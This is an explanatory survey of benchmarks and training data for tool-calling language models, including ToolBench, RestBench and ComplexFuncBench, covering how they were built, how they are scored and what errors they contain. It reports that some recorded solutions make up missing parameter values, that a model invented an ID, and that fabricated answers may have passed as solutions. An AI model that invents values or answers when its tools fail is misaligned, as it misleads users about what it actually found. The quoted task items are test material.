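# Benchmarks and training data for tool-using language models built on real REST APIs: ToolBench and its successors

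## REST APIs, tool-using models and the RapidAPI marketplace

A language model on its own only produces text. To look up today's weather or book a hotel room, it needs another program to do the job and return the result. Researchers call such programs tools. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function that runs outside the model and that the model uses by writing a call with the inputs filled in.

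Many useful tools are web services. A company that holds weather records or hotel listings often lets other people's software use them through an application programming interface (API), a callable function with a name, a set of inputs and an output. From 2023 on, researchers gathered thousands of APIs from the public web to train models to call them and to measure how well they do it. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known collection, ToolBench, which contains 16,464 APIs from the RapidAPI Hub marketplace and 126,486 worked examples of a model using them.

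Programmers use "API" to mean either a whole service or one function within it. Qin and colleagues count each function as an API, so "get today's weather" and "get the five-day forecast" are separate APIs. They call a group of APIs from one provider a tool, a narrower meaning than Wang and colleagues give the word.

### One request and its response

ToolBench is built on REST APIs. REST (representational state transfer) is a style of web service in which a program sends an ordinary web request, like the one a browser sends to open a page, and usually gets a reply in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. The program sends the request to an endpoint, which is an address together with a method. The common methods are GET, for fetching data, and POST, for submitting it.

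OpenWeather, a London company that sells weather data, runs an endpoint for current conditions. Without the server's name, the sample request for London in OpenWeather's *How to start* is:

```
GET /data/2.5/weather?lat=51.508&lon=-0.126&units=metric&appid=YOUR_KEY
```

Everything after the question mark is a parameter. The endpoint requires latitude and longitude. The `units` parameter is optional, and without it the temperature comes back in kelvin. `appid` carries the API key, a string that OpenWeather issues to each registered user and demands with every call, so that it can tell who is calling and what that person's plan allows. The reply, much shortened, is:

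```
{
  "weather": [{"description": "light rain"}],
  "main": {"temp": 18.86, "humidity": 87},
  "rain": {"1h": 0.31},
  "name": "London",
  "cod": 200
}
```

The 200 at the end is the standard web code for success. OpenWeather includes only the fields it has measured or calculated, so on a dry day the `rain` field is missing. The values can also change within minutes. The same guide has a second sample call for London, time-stamped less than four minutes after this one, in which the rain figure had gone from 0.31 to 0.8 millimetres an hour. Both responses were right, so an answer key for "how hard is it raining in London?" would have to be dated to the minute.

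When a call fails, the server returns a numeric error code. According to OpenWeather's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 401 means that the caller left out the API key, got it wrong, used it before OpenWeather had activated it, or asked on a free plan for data that only paying customers get. A 404 means that the server found nothing to match the request, which at OpenWeather can result from a wrong city name or a badly formed request. A 429 means that the caller has exceeded a rate limit, a cap on calls per minute, day or month. OpenWeather's free plan allows 60 calls a minute.

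HTTP error codes don't always show whether a model made a mistake. A 401 or 429 usually results from the experimenter's API key or request rate. A 404 is harder to interpret because it can mean either that the model wrote a bad request or that the provider has taken the endpoint down.

### How a model calls an API

The model writes the name of a function and its inputs, and an ordinary program sends the web request. The format that Qin and colleagues used comes from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), which announced new versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fine-tuned to detect when a user's request needs an outside function and to reply with a call in JSON.

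OpenAI's current guide, *Function calling*, describes a cycle that has hardly changed since. The developer describes each function by its name, what it does and which parameters it takes. OpenAI's sample function, `get_weather`, takes a location and a unit, which must be either Celsius or Fahrenheit. These descriptions go into the prompt along with the user's question. If the question is about the weather in Paris, the model outputs a call to `get_weather` with Paris as the location. The developer's program reads the call, runs the function, which may involve adding a key and sending a web request, and appends the result to the conversation. The model then runs again on the extended conversation and produces either an answer for the user or another call.

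Because the model sees only text, an experimenter can replace the live endpoint behind a call with recorded responses or another language model without changing the format. Function descriptions take up space in the prompt, and OpenAI bills developers for them. It suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions. ToolBench has 16,464 APIs, too many to describe in one prompt. A collection that large needs an API retriever, which searches the whole set for a few candidates and passes only those to the model.

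OpenAI's sample function takes a place name, but OpenWeather's endpoint requires coordinates, so a model using the real service needs at least two calls. Asked about London, it writes a thought noting that the latitude and longitude are missing, calls OpenWeather's geocoding API to convert the place name into coordinates, writes another thought, calls the weather endpoint and answers. This is a linear run, a single pass of thoughts, calls and responses with no backing up. The pattern comes from *ReAct* (2022), where a thought only prepares the next action, without affecting the outside world or bringing back new information. The prompt that Qin and colleagues wrote limits each thought to five sentences and requires the model to end by calling a special function named Finish, either to give an answer or to give up. Because the model can't back up in a linear run, an early mistake stays in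 it. In pilot studies, Qin and colleagues found models stuck in loops, repeatedly calling the same API wrongly, or calling APIs that did not exist.

Some models can do all this from the documentation in the prompt, but others need fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one kind of task. For tool use, each example is a solution path, the recorded sequence of thoughts, API calls and responses that leads from a request to a final answer. Training adjusts the model until it tends to produce the recorded next step. People can write these paths by hand, but Wang and colleagues also list cases where a larger "teacher" model wrote them or where the model in training generated its own. Qin and colleagues used ChatGPT as the teacher and Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model, as the student. They wanted the student to learn how to read an API's documentation and call the API correctly,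 since a model that had only memorised the training APIs would be no help with a new one.

Researchers mostly decide whether an answer solved the task by using an LLM judge, a language model that reads the task and the answer and returns a verdict. They do this because live data rules out a fixed answer key and many different sequences of calls can lead to a good answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) established the method on chat answers, where GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. It also found that most judges strongly preferred whichever answer came first, and that judges preferred long answers even when the extra length was padding. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns against applying the 80% figure to other domains and lists another bias, towards a confident tone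 even when the content is wrong. This bias matters for tool use because a model can write a confident answer even when all its calls failed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for length varies between model families, so a single correction will not work for all judges.

### RapidAPI Hub in 2023

RapidAPI Hub was a marketplace where anyone with an API could list it, set a price, and leave billing and user accounts to RapidAPI. The company claimed more than three million developers as users. In an undated datasheet, it put the number of APIs above 40,000, but it used "API" to mean a provider's whole listing, which ToolBench calls a tool.

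For researchers, the most important feature of RapidAPI was its single key. Collecting a thousand web services one by one means a thousand registrations and nearly as many ways of sending the key. One RapidAPI account and key worked for every API on the marketplace, with one request format. RapidAPI's *API Hub Consumer Quick Start Guide* explains that users must still subscribe separately to a plan for each API that has pricing attached. Many providers offer a free basic plan with a quota, and calls beyond a plan's quota can cost money. RapidAPI's *Response Headers* describes the fields, added to each response, that give the plan's limit, the requests remaining and the seconds until the count resets.

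In 2023, Qin and colleagues report, RapidAPI sorted its listings, or tools, into 49 broad categories such as sports, finance and weather. Each tool contained individual APIs and belonged to one category. RapidAPI also grouped tools into more than 500 collections based on a shared trait, such as Chinese APIs or database APIs, and a tool could be in several collections. ToolBench later used this organization.

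One of the tools that Qin and colleagues reproduce is EntreAPI Faker, in the Data category, which generates test data for software developers. Its APIs return values such as a random date, number or sentence of dummy Latin. Each API is listed with an address, a method, a one-line description and its parameters, some with default values. The first, "Longitute", returns a random longitude, but its `max` parameter is described as "Maximum value for latitude", a mistake that someone designing a test would be unlikely to include.

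The quality of a listing depended largely on its provider. According to RapidAPI's *API Listing Overview*, RapidAPI filled in some fields automatically but left others, including sample responses, to the provider. Providers could also retire old versions, which made them unusable. The company acknowledged in its *FAQs* that some listed APIs did not work as advertised. It published a "service level" for each listing, the share of successful calls over the past 30 days, but calculated this by comparing success codes (the 200s) with server failures (the 500s), so a listing would not be marked down even if it returned 404 to every request.

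### Why researchers wanted real APIs, and what they gave up

Researchers could have written their own functions, and several groups had done something close to that. Qin and colleagues compare ToolBench with four earlier datasets from 2023, none of which had both a large number of APIs and real responses. APIBench, built for the Gorilla model, had 1,645 APIs but never executed a call. ToolAlpaca had 400 and simulated the responses. API-Bank executed calls, but on only 53 APIs, and an unrelated dataset also named ToolBench covered 232 APIs from eight tools.

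A marketplace offers variety, because thousands of providers had already built services that no research group would have the time or imagination to invent. It also offers real responses, which a model needs to decide its next step. A dataset without them teaches a model to write only the first call. The documentation is useful too, because providers wrote it for strangers, with gaps and errors like those in EntreAPI Faker. A model that copes with it has shown more than one that copes with tidy descriptions from the people who also wrote the test.

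Researchers who used RapidAPI did not control its services. A provider could change a response format, tighten a quota or shut down without notice, and the marketplace itself changed owners in 2024. Qin and colleagues anticipated some of this, and did not fix a correct solution to each test task partly because RapidAPI's services change over time. They also called it crucial that competing models be tested on the same version of every API, which only the providers could have guaranteed. The sample prompt they used to have ChatGPT invent tasks already contains a hotel tool with three APIs, two of them marked "(Deprecated)". There was also no common way to describe services to models; the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for this, came later.

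### Coverage, stability and realism

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) argues that the environments used to train and test models tend to favour one or two of stability, scalability and realness over the rest. These three properties, slightly adapted, are useful for comparing datasets and test set-ups.

Coverage is the number of APIs and kinds of service that a dataset or test includes, and scalability is how easily that number can grow. Stability means that a call that works today will still work next month and return the same response or an equally good one. Without it, scores from different dates aren't comparable, because the later model may have faced a harder test or one with more broken APIs. Realism is how closely the tasks, documentation and responses match what a developer encounters on a live service, including misspellings and 429 (rate-limit) errors.

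The request for London's weather shows how these conflict. Sending it to the live endpoint is highly realistic, but the response is out of date within minutes. An experimenter could save that response and replay it, which keeps the result stable, but the recording has no data for Leeds. A language model could instead stand in for the endpoint, as an "API simulator", and produce a plausible reply for any city, but the reply would match the actual weather only by chance.

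## RestBench: 94 APIs from two well-documented services

*RestGPT* (Song, Xiong et al., 2023) introduced RestBench in June 2023, a month before ToolBench appeared. The benchmark covers only two services, with 54 APIs from TMDB, a film database, and 40 from Spotify, the music player. The TMDB tasks test whether a model can look things up in a specialised database, and the Spotify tasks test whether it can operate an application, since Spotify's APIs can create playlists, skip tracks and change the volume.

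Six language-technology researchers wrote requests for various combinations of APIs, along with the calls that would solve each one. Two others checked that every request was solvable and every solution correct. The test set has 100 TMDB tasks and 57 Spotify tasks. Two calls are enough for 66 of the TMDB tasks, and only 11 of the 157 tasks need four. One of the longer tasks is to make a playlist of three Mariah Carey songs and name it "Love Mariah". The model has to search for the songs, look up the user's ID, create the playlist and add the songs to it.

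### What an OpenAPI specification contains

Song and colleagues obtained an OpenAPI specification for both services. This is a file, in JSON or a similar plain-text format called YAML, that describes a REST API in a standard layout. For each endpoint it gives the path, the method, a description, the parameters with their types and default values, the possible error codes and sometimes a sample response. It also gives a response schema, which lists the name and type of every field in the reply. In outline, the entry for TMDB's film search is:

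```
GET /search/movie
  parameters
    query      text, required
    page       integer, default 1
    language   text, default en-US
    region     country code, in capitals
  response
    results        list of films, each with
                   title (text), release_date (text),
                   vote_average (number), ...
    total_pages    integer
    total_results  integer
```

A model with this entry in its prompt can work out, before making any call, that the results come in pages and that the titles are inside `results`.

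### One task, step by step

RestGPT, the system Song and colleagues built to use these files, splits the work between several prompts to a language model. A planner decides what to do next, an API selector chooses the endpoint, and an executor makes the call. Within the executor, a caller writes the request and a parser extracts the answer. Each prompt contains only the part of the specification it needs, because the whole file would take up too much space.

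In one published example, the question is how many films Sofia Coppola has directed. The planner's first subtask, written in ordinary English, is to search for her. The API selector, whose prompt describes every endpoint, picks `GET /search/person`. The caller gets the full documentation for that endpoint and writes the web request with "Sofia Coppola" as the `query` parameter. It also instructs the parser to return her ID.

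TMDB's responses can be very long, and one that Song and colleagues reproduce has 694 lines. The parser therefore uses the response schema to write a short Python program that extracts the field. RestGPT runs the program on the response, and if the program crashes, the model reads the JSON directly. In this example the result is 1769, Coppola's ID in the database.

The planner then writes a second subtask, to get the number of films directed by Coppola (1769). The selector picks `GET /person/1769/movie_credits`, the parser returns a list of 14 titles, and the planner outputs 14 as the answer.

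The selector sometimes finishes only part of a subtask. For a request about Leonardo DiCaprio's latest film, the selector's first call only looked up his ID, so the planner responded with "Continue" and repeated the subtask with the ID filled in. Song and colleagues call this coarse-to-fine online planning. It is coarse-to-fine because the planner writes a subtask in English before the selector chooses an API, and online because the planner receives each result before it writes the next step.

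### How Song and colleagues scored it

Another RestBench task is to find the director of today's most trending film. The answer changes daily, but the model should always call TMDB's trending endpoint and then its credits endpoint. Song and colleagues therefore recorded the correct sequence of calls, or path, for each task instead of the answer. They reported two main figures. The correct path rate is the share of tasks in which the model made all the annotated calls in the right order, even if it made others in between. The success rate is the share in which a human evaluator judged that the model had fulfilled the request.

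The RestGPT paper compares RestGPT with four other planning methods. The offline method writes a whole plan before making any call and can't revise it. DEPS revises its plan after feedback. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting in a single linear run. Reflexion adds a written reflection after a failed attempt and, in this experiment, one retry. All five methods ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and the other four used RestGPT's executor, so the comparison mainly tests planning.

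| Method | TMDB success | TMDB correct path | Spotify success | Spotify correct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 29.0% | 33.0% | 14.5% | 36.4% |
| DEPS | 38.0% | 43.0% | 19.3% | 43.8% |
| ReAct | 44.0% | 57.0% | 54.5% | 49.1% |
| Reflexion | 52.0% | 59.0% | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| RestGPT | 75.0% | 79.0% | 72.7% | 74.5% |

RestGPT's lead of 23 tasks out of 100 on TMDB is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead on Spotify is less certain because it is only about six tasks, and Song and colleagues seem to have scored the two methods on slightly different sets. RestGPT's 72.7% corresponds to 40 of 55 tasks, while Reflexion's 59.6% corresponds to 34 of 57.

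Without the planner, RestGPT is the same as the ReAct row. Without the parser's Python programs, success fell to 46% on TMDB and 47.3% on Spotify, so reading long JSON correctly mattered about as much as planning. The underlying model mattered more than either. Success was 68% and 69.1% with ChatGPT but only 9% and 12.7% with the open model Vicuna-13B, and Llama 2 13B produced no valid plans.

The correct path rate can overstate or understate a model's success. The annotated paths contain placeholders such as `{movie_id}`, so a model can match the path while requesting data on the wrong film. A model can also complete a task without following the annotated path. The ChatGPT version solved 68 TMDB tasks but followed the annotated path in only 65, so it solved at least three another way.

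Most of RestGPT's errors occurred in planning and API selection. In one failed run, the selector made up an ID for the television series *The Witcher* instead of searching for it. In another, the user wanted to know which song was playing. The first call returned the right title, "LOVE Destiny", but the planner repeated the request, and the parser's program then extracted the album title, "A BEST", which RestGPT gave as its answer. Researchers later used RestBench to test search methods that let a model return to an earlier step after a bad call.

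### Three other datasets from 2023

For *API-Bank* (2023), Li, Zhao and colleagues had engineers write the APIs themselves. The first version had 53 tools, 264 dialogues and 568 calls, according to *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), and the revised version has 73 APIs, 314 dialogues and 753 calls. The work took 98 person-days. Results from some of the APIs, such as web search, would normally change from week to week, so Li and colleagues recorded the results for every query in the test dialogues and hard-coded them. A call counts as correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the annotated call and returns the same result. *MATCH* (2026) still used API-Bank to score a newly trained model, which got 72.19%.

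*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,645 calls from three public hubs of machine-learning models and used GPT-4 to write ten requests for each. In this dataset, APIBench, an "API" is a line of code that loads a model, such as an image classifier. Patil and colleagues scored each line without running it. They parsed it into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together, and checked whether it matched an entry in the dataset on the arguments that mattered. They counted a call that matched no entry at all as a hallucination.

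By this measure, their fine-tuned model Gorilla got 83.79% on TensorFlow Hub without documentation in the prompt. GPT-4 got 18.20% and hallucinated in 78.65% of cases. The gap is partly due to training, since Gorilla had trained on this collection and GPT-4 had to recall exact names from memory. Qin and colleagues later tested ToolLLaMA, their model trained on ToolBench, on the same data.

Language models wrote almost all of the data in *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023), starting from the names and short introductions of 500 services on a public list. ChatGPT expanded each introduction into full documentation and an OpenAPI specification. Language models then played a user, an assistant and the service itself, which produced 3,938 worked examples. The services did not have to be working, and the specifications describe functions that a service of that kind might have. After training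 on these examples, the small model Vicuna could compete with GPT-3.5 on tools that were not in its training examples.

| Dataset | Size | Real calls | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RestBench | 94 APIs, 157 test tasks | Yes, to live services | 144 of 157 |
| API-Bank (revised) | 73 APIs, 314 test dialogues | Calls run, on APIs written for the test | Some |
| APIBench | 1,645 APIs, 16,450 requests | No, only the text of the call is checked | None |
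| ToolAlpaca | Over 400 tools, 3,938 examples | No, a language model invents the response | Some, within one tool |

### ComplexFuncBench

*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) is small like RestBench, but it has harder tasks and uses fixed API responses. It includes 43 Booking.com APIs from RapidAPI, covering hotels, flights, car rental, attractions and taxis. The descriptions on RapidAPI were incomplete and sometimes wrong, so Zhong and colleagues corrected them by hand.

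GPT-4o drafted 1,000 requests and the API calls to answer them. Many of the drafts failed at the first call, so annotators picked 100 of the better ones, repaired them and reduced each to the shortest sequence of calls that answered the request. GPT-4o and junior annotators then wrote nine variants of each by changing details such as cities and dates. The 1,000 finished samples need an average of 5.07 calls. Annotators also edited the recorded responses so that only one sequence of calls would work. For example, a search for New York can return several location IDs for places such as downtown and the airports, and the annotators kept only one.

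During a test, a scoring program compares each call with the annotated ones. It accepts an exact match, a call that would return the same response, or a call that GPT-4o classifies as equivalent, such as one with "NY" for "New York". The model then receives the recorded response. Any other call gets an error message, even if Booking.com would have answered it. This keeps scores comparable over time but penalises a model that finds a different workable route.

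In January 2025, the best models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed 61.0% of tasks, and GPT-4o, which completed 60.5%. The best open model, Qwen2.5-72B, completed 40.1%, and Llama 3.1 405B completed only 4.0%. Most errors were wrong parameter values. For example, to find hotels with a pool, a model must first call an API that lists the filters, find Booking.com's code for a pool, `facility::433`, and copy it into the search. About a fifth of the errors by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o came from stopping before making all the necessary calls.

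In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported ComplexFuncBench scores of 66.5% for a newer version of GPT-4o and 65.5% for GPT-4.1. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored only 47.6% and 17.6%, although both did far better than GPT-4o on competition mathematics.

### Successors in 2026

RestBench needed human evaluators partly because Spotify tasks change data, and the text of a model's answer doesn't prove that the change took place. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) automates this check using isolated copies of four workplace services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) that start from the same data every time. After each of 224 tasks, a program compares the database with its state before the task. The task fails if the expected change is missing or if anything else has changed, so a model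 that deletes the right file and also a wrong one gets no credit. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best of nine models, passing 76% of tasks. The copies only have to behave like the real services for the requests that the tasks use, so a model that makes an unusual request may get a response that the real service would not give.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) moves further from real services, with chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks in an invented API world. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses live endpoints instead. Its benchmark, KOPA-Bench, has 145 tasks and 2,318 functions across ten Korean public platforms, covering areas such as law, transport and finance. Experts wrote the tasks and the best path for each, as in RestBench, but the average task needs five calls. The models struggled with code lookups and multi-page responses, often answering from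 the first page alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest single-attempt score on KOPA-Bench, 46.6%. It solved 82.1% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, so it could do most of them, but not reliably. GPT-5.1 rose only from 37.1% with one attempt to 46.9% with four. Because the endpoints are live, later scores may not be comparable with these.

### What a few good APIs can test

With two well-documented services, researchers can check every task by hand and trace a failure to the planner, the selector or the parser. They can also be fairly confident that the model caused the failure, which is much harder to establish with thousands of endpoints of uneven quality. Small benchmarks are also good for testing dependent calls, where a model needs an ID or code from one response for the next request.

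RestBench's well-documented APIs are a poor test of how a model copes with bad documentation. Zhong and colleagues corrected RapidAPI's mistakes before testing any models, and *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) argues that benchmarks like theirs give overly optimistic results because they leave out such problems. Its examples include a `temperature` parameter whose description omits the unit.

Success on one service may not carry over to others. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the Booking.com APIs and tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a broad test of tool use. Accuracy on web-search tasks rose from 3.5% to 10.5%, but the overall score rose by only 1.8 points. Kim and colleagues had better results when the new services resembled those used in training. They trained a small model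 on data from some of the Korean platforms and tested it on 31 tasks from platforms left out of training. The share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts rose by 22.6 points.

RestBench is also a weak test of finding the right API in a large collection, because a description of all 54 TMDB endpoints fits in the selector's prompt. Song and colleagues chose 15 tasks that ten TMDB APIs could solve and gradually added distractor APIs. The other methods got worse and RestGPT hardly changed, but all the distractors came from TMDB.

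## ToolBench: 16,464 APIs collected from RapidAPI Hub

Song and colleagues had people write and check all 157 RestBench tasks. That approach could not produce enough examples to train a model on thousands of APIs. At API-Bank's pace of 314 dialogues in 98 person-days, ToolBench's 126,486 examples would have taken more than a hundred person-years. Qin and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT do most of the work. People contributed 48 sample requests, samples of shortened API responses and a few checks on the results.

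To build ToolBench, Qin and colleagues collected APIs, had ChatGPT write requests that would need them, and then had ChatGPT solve the requests by calling the live services. They discarded a large share of the material along the way.

| Material | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 10,853 | 3,451 | 32% |
| APIs | 53,190 | 16,464 | 31% |
| Requests | 197,479 | 126,486, each with a solution path | 64% |

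### Collecting and filtering the APIs

Qin and colleagues don't explain how they chose which RapidAPI tools to crawl. RapidAPI gives an undated figure of more than 40,000 listings, almost four times the number of tools they crawled. For each tool they saved the name, description, host address and list of APIs. For each API they saved the description, method, parameters, request body, sample code and a sample response. They did not rewrite this documentation, so a provider's mistakes reach the model unchanged.

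Qin and colleagues then tested the APIs with real calls. A basic test removed those that did not work at all, such as ones that returned a 404. They next looked at a sample response from each remaining API. They dropped APIs that returned error messages or web page source code instead of data, and those that were consistently slow, though they don't give the cut-off. Reading the responses helps because a server can send an error message with a success code.

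The average tool had 4.9 APIs before filtering and 4.8 after. If APIs had failed at random, most large tools would have kept only a few of their APIs. The steady average suggests that a provider's APIs usually passed or failed together.

Passing the filter means only that an API worked when Qin and colleagues tried it in 2023, and many had stopped working by the time of a later scan for the benchmark StableToolBench. An API can also return a good sample response and still have incorrect documentation.

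### Writing requests to fit the APIs

Qin and colleagues generated requests by starting from the APIs rather than from users' needs. They sampled a few APIs at a time, gave ChatGPT the documentation and had it invent requests that would use them. This let them cover the whole collection and gave them a list of relevant APIs for each request. They later used these lists to train an API retriever.

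Each prompt included three example requests, drawn at random from 12 that people had written for single tools or 36 for several tools. ChatGPT had to write ten new requests at a time, each at least 30 words long and needing two to five APIs. The requests could not say which APIs to use, and the last three had to describe long, complicated situations. ChatGPT also had to make up details that the APIs would require, such as a street address or company name. Qin and colleagues discarded any request for which ChatGPT had listed an API that was not in the sample of APIs.

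They sampled APIs in three ways, which produced three sets of requests. Some later papers call them G1, G2 and G3.

| Set | APIs shown to ChatGPT | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | APIs from one tool | 87,413 |
| I2 | Up to three APIs from each of 2 to 5 tools in the same category | 84,815 |
| I3 | Up to three APIs from each of 2 to 5 tools in the same collection | 25,251 |

Most tools on RapidAPI have little to do with each other, so a random handful rarely fits into one natural request. Qin and colleagues therefore used RapidAPI's categories and collections to find tools that were more likely to belong together.

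A shared category is only weak evidence that two APIs are useful together. The Data category includes EntreAPI Faker, which generates test data. An example in Liu, Peng and colleagues' *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on checking tool calls, places a YouTube search tool in the same category. There is no obvious reason to use both at once.

### A cat, a basketball player and a hotel

Qin and colleagues included an example request in their prompt for multi-tool requests. It uses three tools, one for basketball news, one for cat facts and one for finding hotels. The user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe, the basketball player, and hold a party to celebrate its birth. The user asks for cat facts and NBA news as inspiration for the name, and for a hotel near home in downtown Houston for the party.

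Every part of this request is there because a tool can supply it. Someone already naming a cat after Kobe doesn't need a random cat fact to choose the name, and few people would book a hotel for a kitten's birthday. The user also leaves out the date and number of guests, which a real person planning a party would probably mention.

The request is also easier than its length suggests, because a model could look up the cat facts, the news and the hotel in any order. The only likely dependency is within the hotel tool, where a model may have to look up a location before listing the hotels there. RestBench's Mariah Carey task, by contrast, is a chain of dependent calls.

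Some of the human-written samples that ChatGPT was supposed to imitate have similar problems. In one published sample, the tools provide business quotes, random words, news articles and a list of the chemical elements. One request, from someone planning a surprise birthday party, asks for themes, news about party trends and details of local hotels. None of the tools has hotel data, so the request can't be fully answered. Another asks for cricket articles about the health benefits of sport, and also which chemical elements are associated with exercise.

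Such failures are hard to prevent because each request in ToolBench was written before the search for its solution. Zhou, Uehara and colleagues (2025) argue in *ToolGrad* that this order makes it almost impossible to guarantee that a request is solvable, and they found requests in ToolBench's test set that the supplied APIs could not answer. Their method first finds a working set of calls, then writes a request to match.

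### Solving the requests with live calls

ChatGPT next tried to solve all 197,479 requests. Qin and colleagues gave it every API in the original sample as a callable function, including those the request did not need. ChatGPT followed the usual cycle of thoughts, calls and live responses, but used a search procedure called DFSDT, which lets the model back up and try another call after a failure.

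ToolBench includes only the solution paths that passed. This filter removed about 71,000 requests and left 126,486 examples. ToolLLM reports 469,585 real API calls in the dataset, or about 3.7 per example.

This filter favours requests that ChatGPT could already handle. Zhou and colleagues object that this trains a student model only on problems its teacher can solve, which makes it hard for the student to outperform the teacher.

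Some API responses were too long for the models to process, so Qin and colleagues shortened them by removing unimportant fields. They had ChatGPT choose these fields once for each API, whereas RestGPT wrote a new extraction program for each response. ChatGPT based its choice on the API's documentation, one sample response and three examples of shortening by experts. Qin and colleagues removed the fields whenever a response exceeded 1,024 tokens (short words or parts of words). If it was still too long, they kept only the first 1,024 tokens.

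The choice of fields did not depend on the request. If ChatGPT had classed a film's running time as unimportant, a user who asked for it might get no answer, even though the API had returned it. Cutting off the end of a response also loses the later entries in a long list. Qin and colleagues report that human evaluators found the shortened responses kept the important information, but give no figures.

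### Errors in the requests and solutions

In *Quality Matters* (2024), Iskander, Cohen and colleagues later used ChatGPT to check how many of about 125,000 examples from ToolBench's released training set were sound. They also checked the simulated dataset ToolAlpaca.

When asked directly whether a request was specific enough, ChatGPT agreed with human annotators on only 54% of a small sample, hardly better than guessing. Iskander and colleagues therefore had it list the details the APIs would need and then extract each one from the request. A request failed if any detail was missing. This raised agreement to 74%. To find requests whose parts did not belong together, they had ChatGPT judge whether each sentence followed logically from the one before.

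| Error | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Request lacks necessary details | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Parts of the request don't belong together | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| The APIs provided can't answer the request | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| **At least one error in the request** | **47.3%** | **27.2%** |
| Wrong or missing parameter values | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Calls don't cover the whole request | 33.6% | 13.6% |
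| Unnecessary calls | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| **At least one error in the calls** | **74.4%** | **35.5%** |
| **At least one error anywhere** | **84.0%** | **44.8%** |

In one faulty request, the user asks about a famous actor's films without naming the actor. In another, the user wants to create a temporary email address, but the APIs can only list the available domains and fetch a message by its ID. Other errors are in the calls. When a user asks for the weather at "a specific location", the recorded solution looks up San Francisco, which the user never mentioned. A model trained on that example learns to make up a missing value instead of asking for it.

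Iskander and colleagues compared the checker's results with their own judgments on 50 ToolBench examples. The checker caught 90% of the faulty requests, but 28% of the requests it flagged were fine. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, about 38% of the requests are faulty, rather than 47%. The same correction lowers the 84% figure to about 79%. Fifty examples are too few for a precise estimate, but the true figures are unlikely to be small.

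The overall figure also includes examples whose only fault is a single unnecessary call, even if the final answer is right. ChatGPT found its solutions partly by trial and error, so some unnecessary calls were to be expected. Wrong parameter values are more serious because they teach the model to call APIs badly. Zhou and colleagues also found wrong calls in the solutions that ToolBench presents as correct.

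Iskander and colleagues suggest two reasons why ToolBench did worse than ToolAlpaca. Its requests can need up to five calls, while ToolAlpaca's need at most two related tools, and its documentation comes from real providers and is not always clear. The widest relative gap in the table is in requests whose parts don't belong together, as one would expect from a method that combines several tools and then writes a request that uses them all.

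Iskander and colleagues also measured how the errors affected training. They first reviewed 674 of ToolBench's 1,100 test requests by hand, repairing some and discarding others, which left 420. They then trained copies of a small model, LLaMA-7B, on different parts of the data. The copy trained on 10,000 random examples passed 35% of the test requests, and the copy trained on 10,000 examples in which the checker had found no errors passed 52%. A copy trained on the 73,000 examples that Qin and colleagues had used for their published model passed 45%.

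The gain over the random sample is too large to be due to chance. The seven-point lead over the full set is less certain with only 420 test requests, but the filtered set was about a seventh the size. Most of ToolBench's data therefore added little or nothing to what the model learned.

### Whether failed attempts entered the training data

Qin and colleagues kept only the paths that passed, but their published definition of a pass, written for scoring models, includes some failures. A path that ends with the model giving up, or only apologising that the tools are unavailable, can pass if the request is unsolvable or if the model has tried all the APIs and found nothing useful. Qin and colleagues don't say whether they used a stricter definition for the training data or removed such paths afterwards.

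The search procedure makes training paths less likely to end in giving up, because choosing to give up sends ChatGPT back to try something else. But if ChatGPT gives an apology as its final answer, that would count as a finished answer, and the judge could pass it.

The unsolvable requests are indirect evidence that this happened. Iskander and colleagues estimated that they make up 18.2% of the training set, yet every request in the set comes with a solution path that passed. Unless the checker was wrong about nearly all the unsolvable requests, many of their paths must contain a refusal, a partial answer or an invented one. A few refusals might be useful, since a model should admit when its tools have failed, but invented answers would be harmful. The published description is not detailed enough to show how many of each there are.

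### What 49 categories cover

The 49 categories include weather, sports, finance, social media and e-commerce. The categories are RapidAPI's, and their contents depend on what providers chose to list. Qin and colleagues don't report how many APIs each category contains, so it is unclear how evenly the collection is spread across them. The tools that appear in the paper include ones for hotels, news, random words and making pictures out of keyboard characters.

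The quality of the entries also varies. Zhou and colleagues found APIs named "test_v5" and "test_for_test", which look like leftovers from providers' testing. Such an API can pass ToolBench's filter if it responds quickly and returns data. Zhou and colleagues removed poorly described APIs before using the collection to make their own training set.

Even a sensible entry can omit details a model needs. One of EntreAPI Faker's APIs returns a random date in the past and has an optional parameter called `refDate`. The documentation describes it as "Starting reference date" and lists its type as text, with no default or sample value. It doesn't specify whether to write 2023-07-01, 07/01/2023 or something else. This is realistic, because developers meet the same problem, but a failed call may be as much the fault of the documentation as of the model.

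ToolBench's wide range of APIs does not guarantee that its requests cover a wide range of user needs. Qin and colleagues wrote the single-tool requests by going through the collection tool by tool, averaging about 25 requests per tool. They did not weight the tools by how many people use them, so they covered a little-used dummy text generator as well as a popular weather service.

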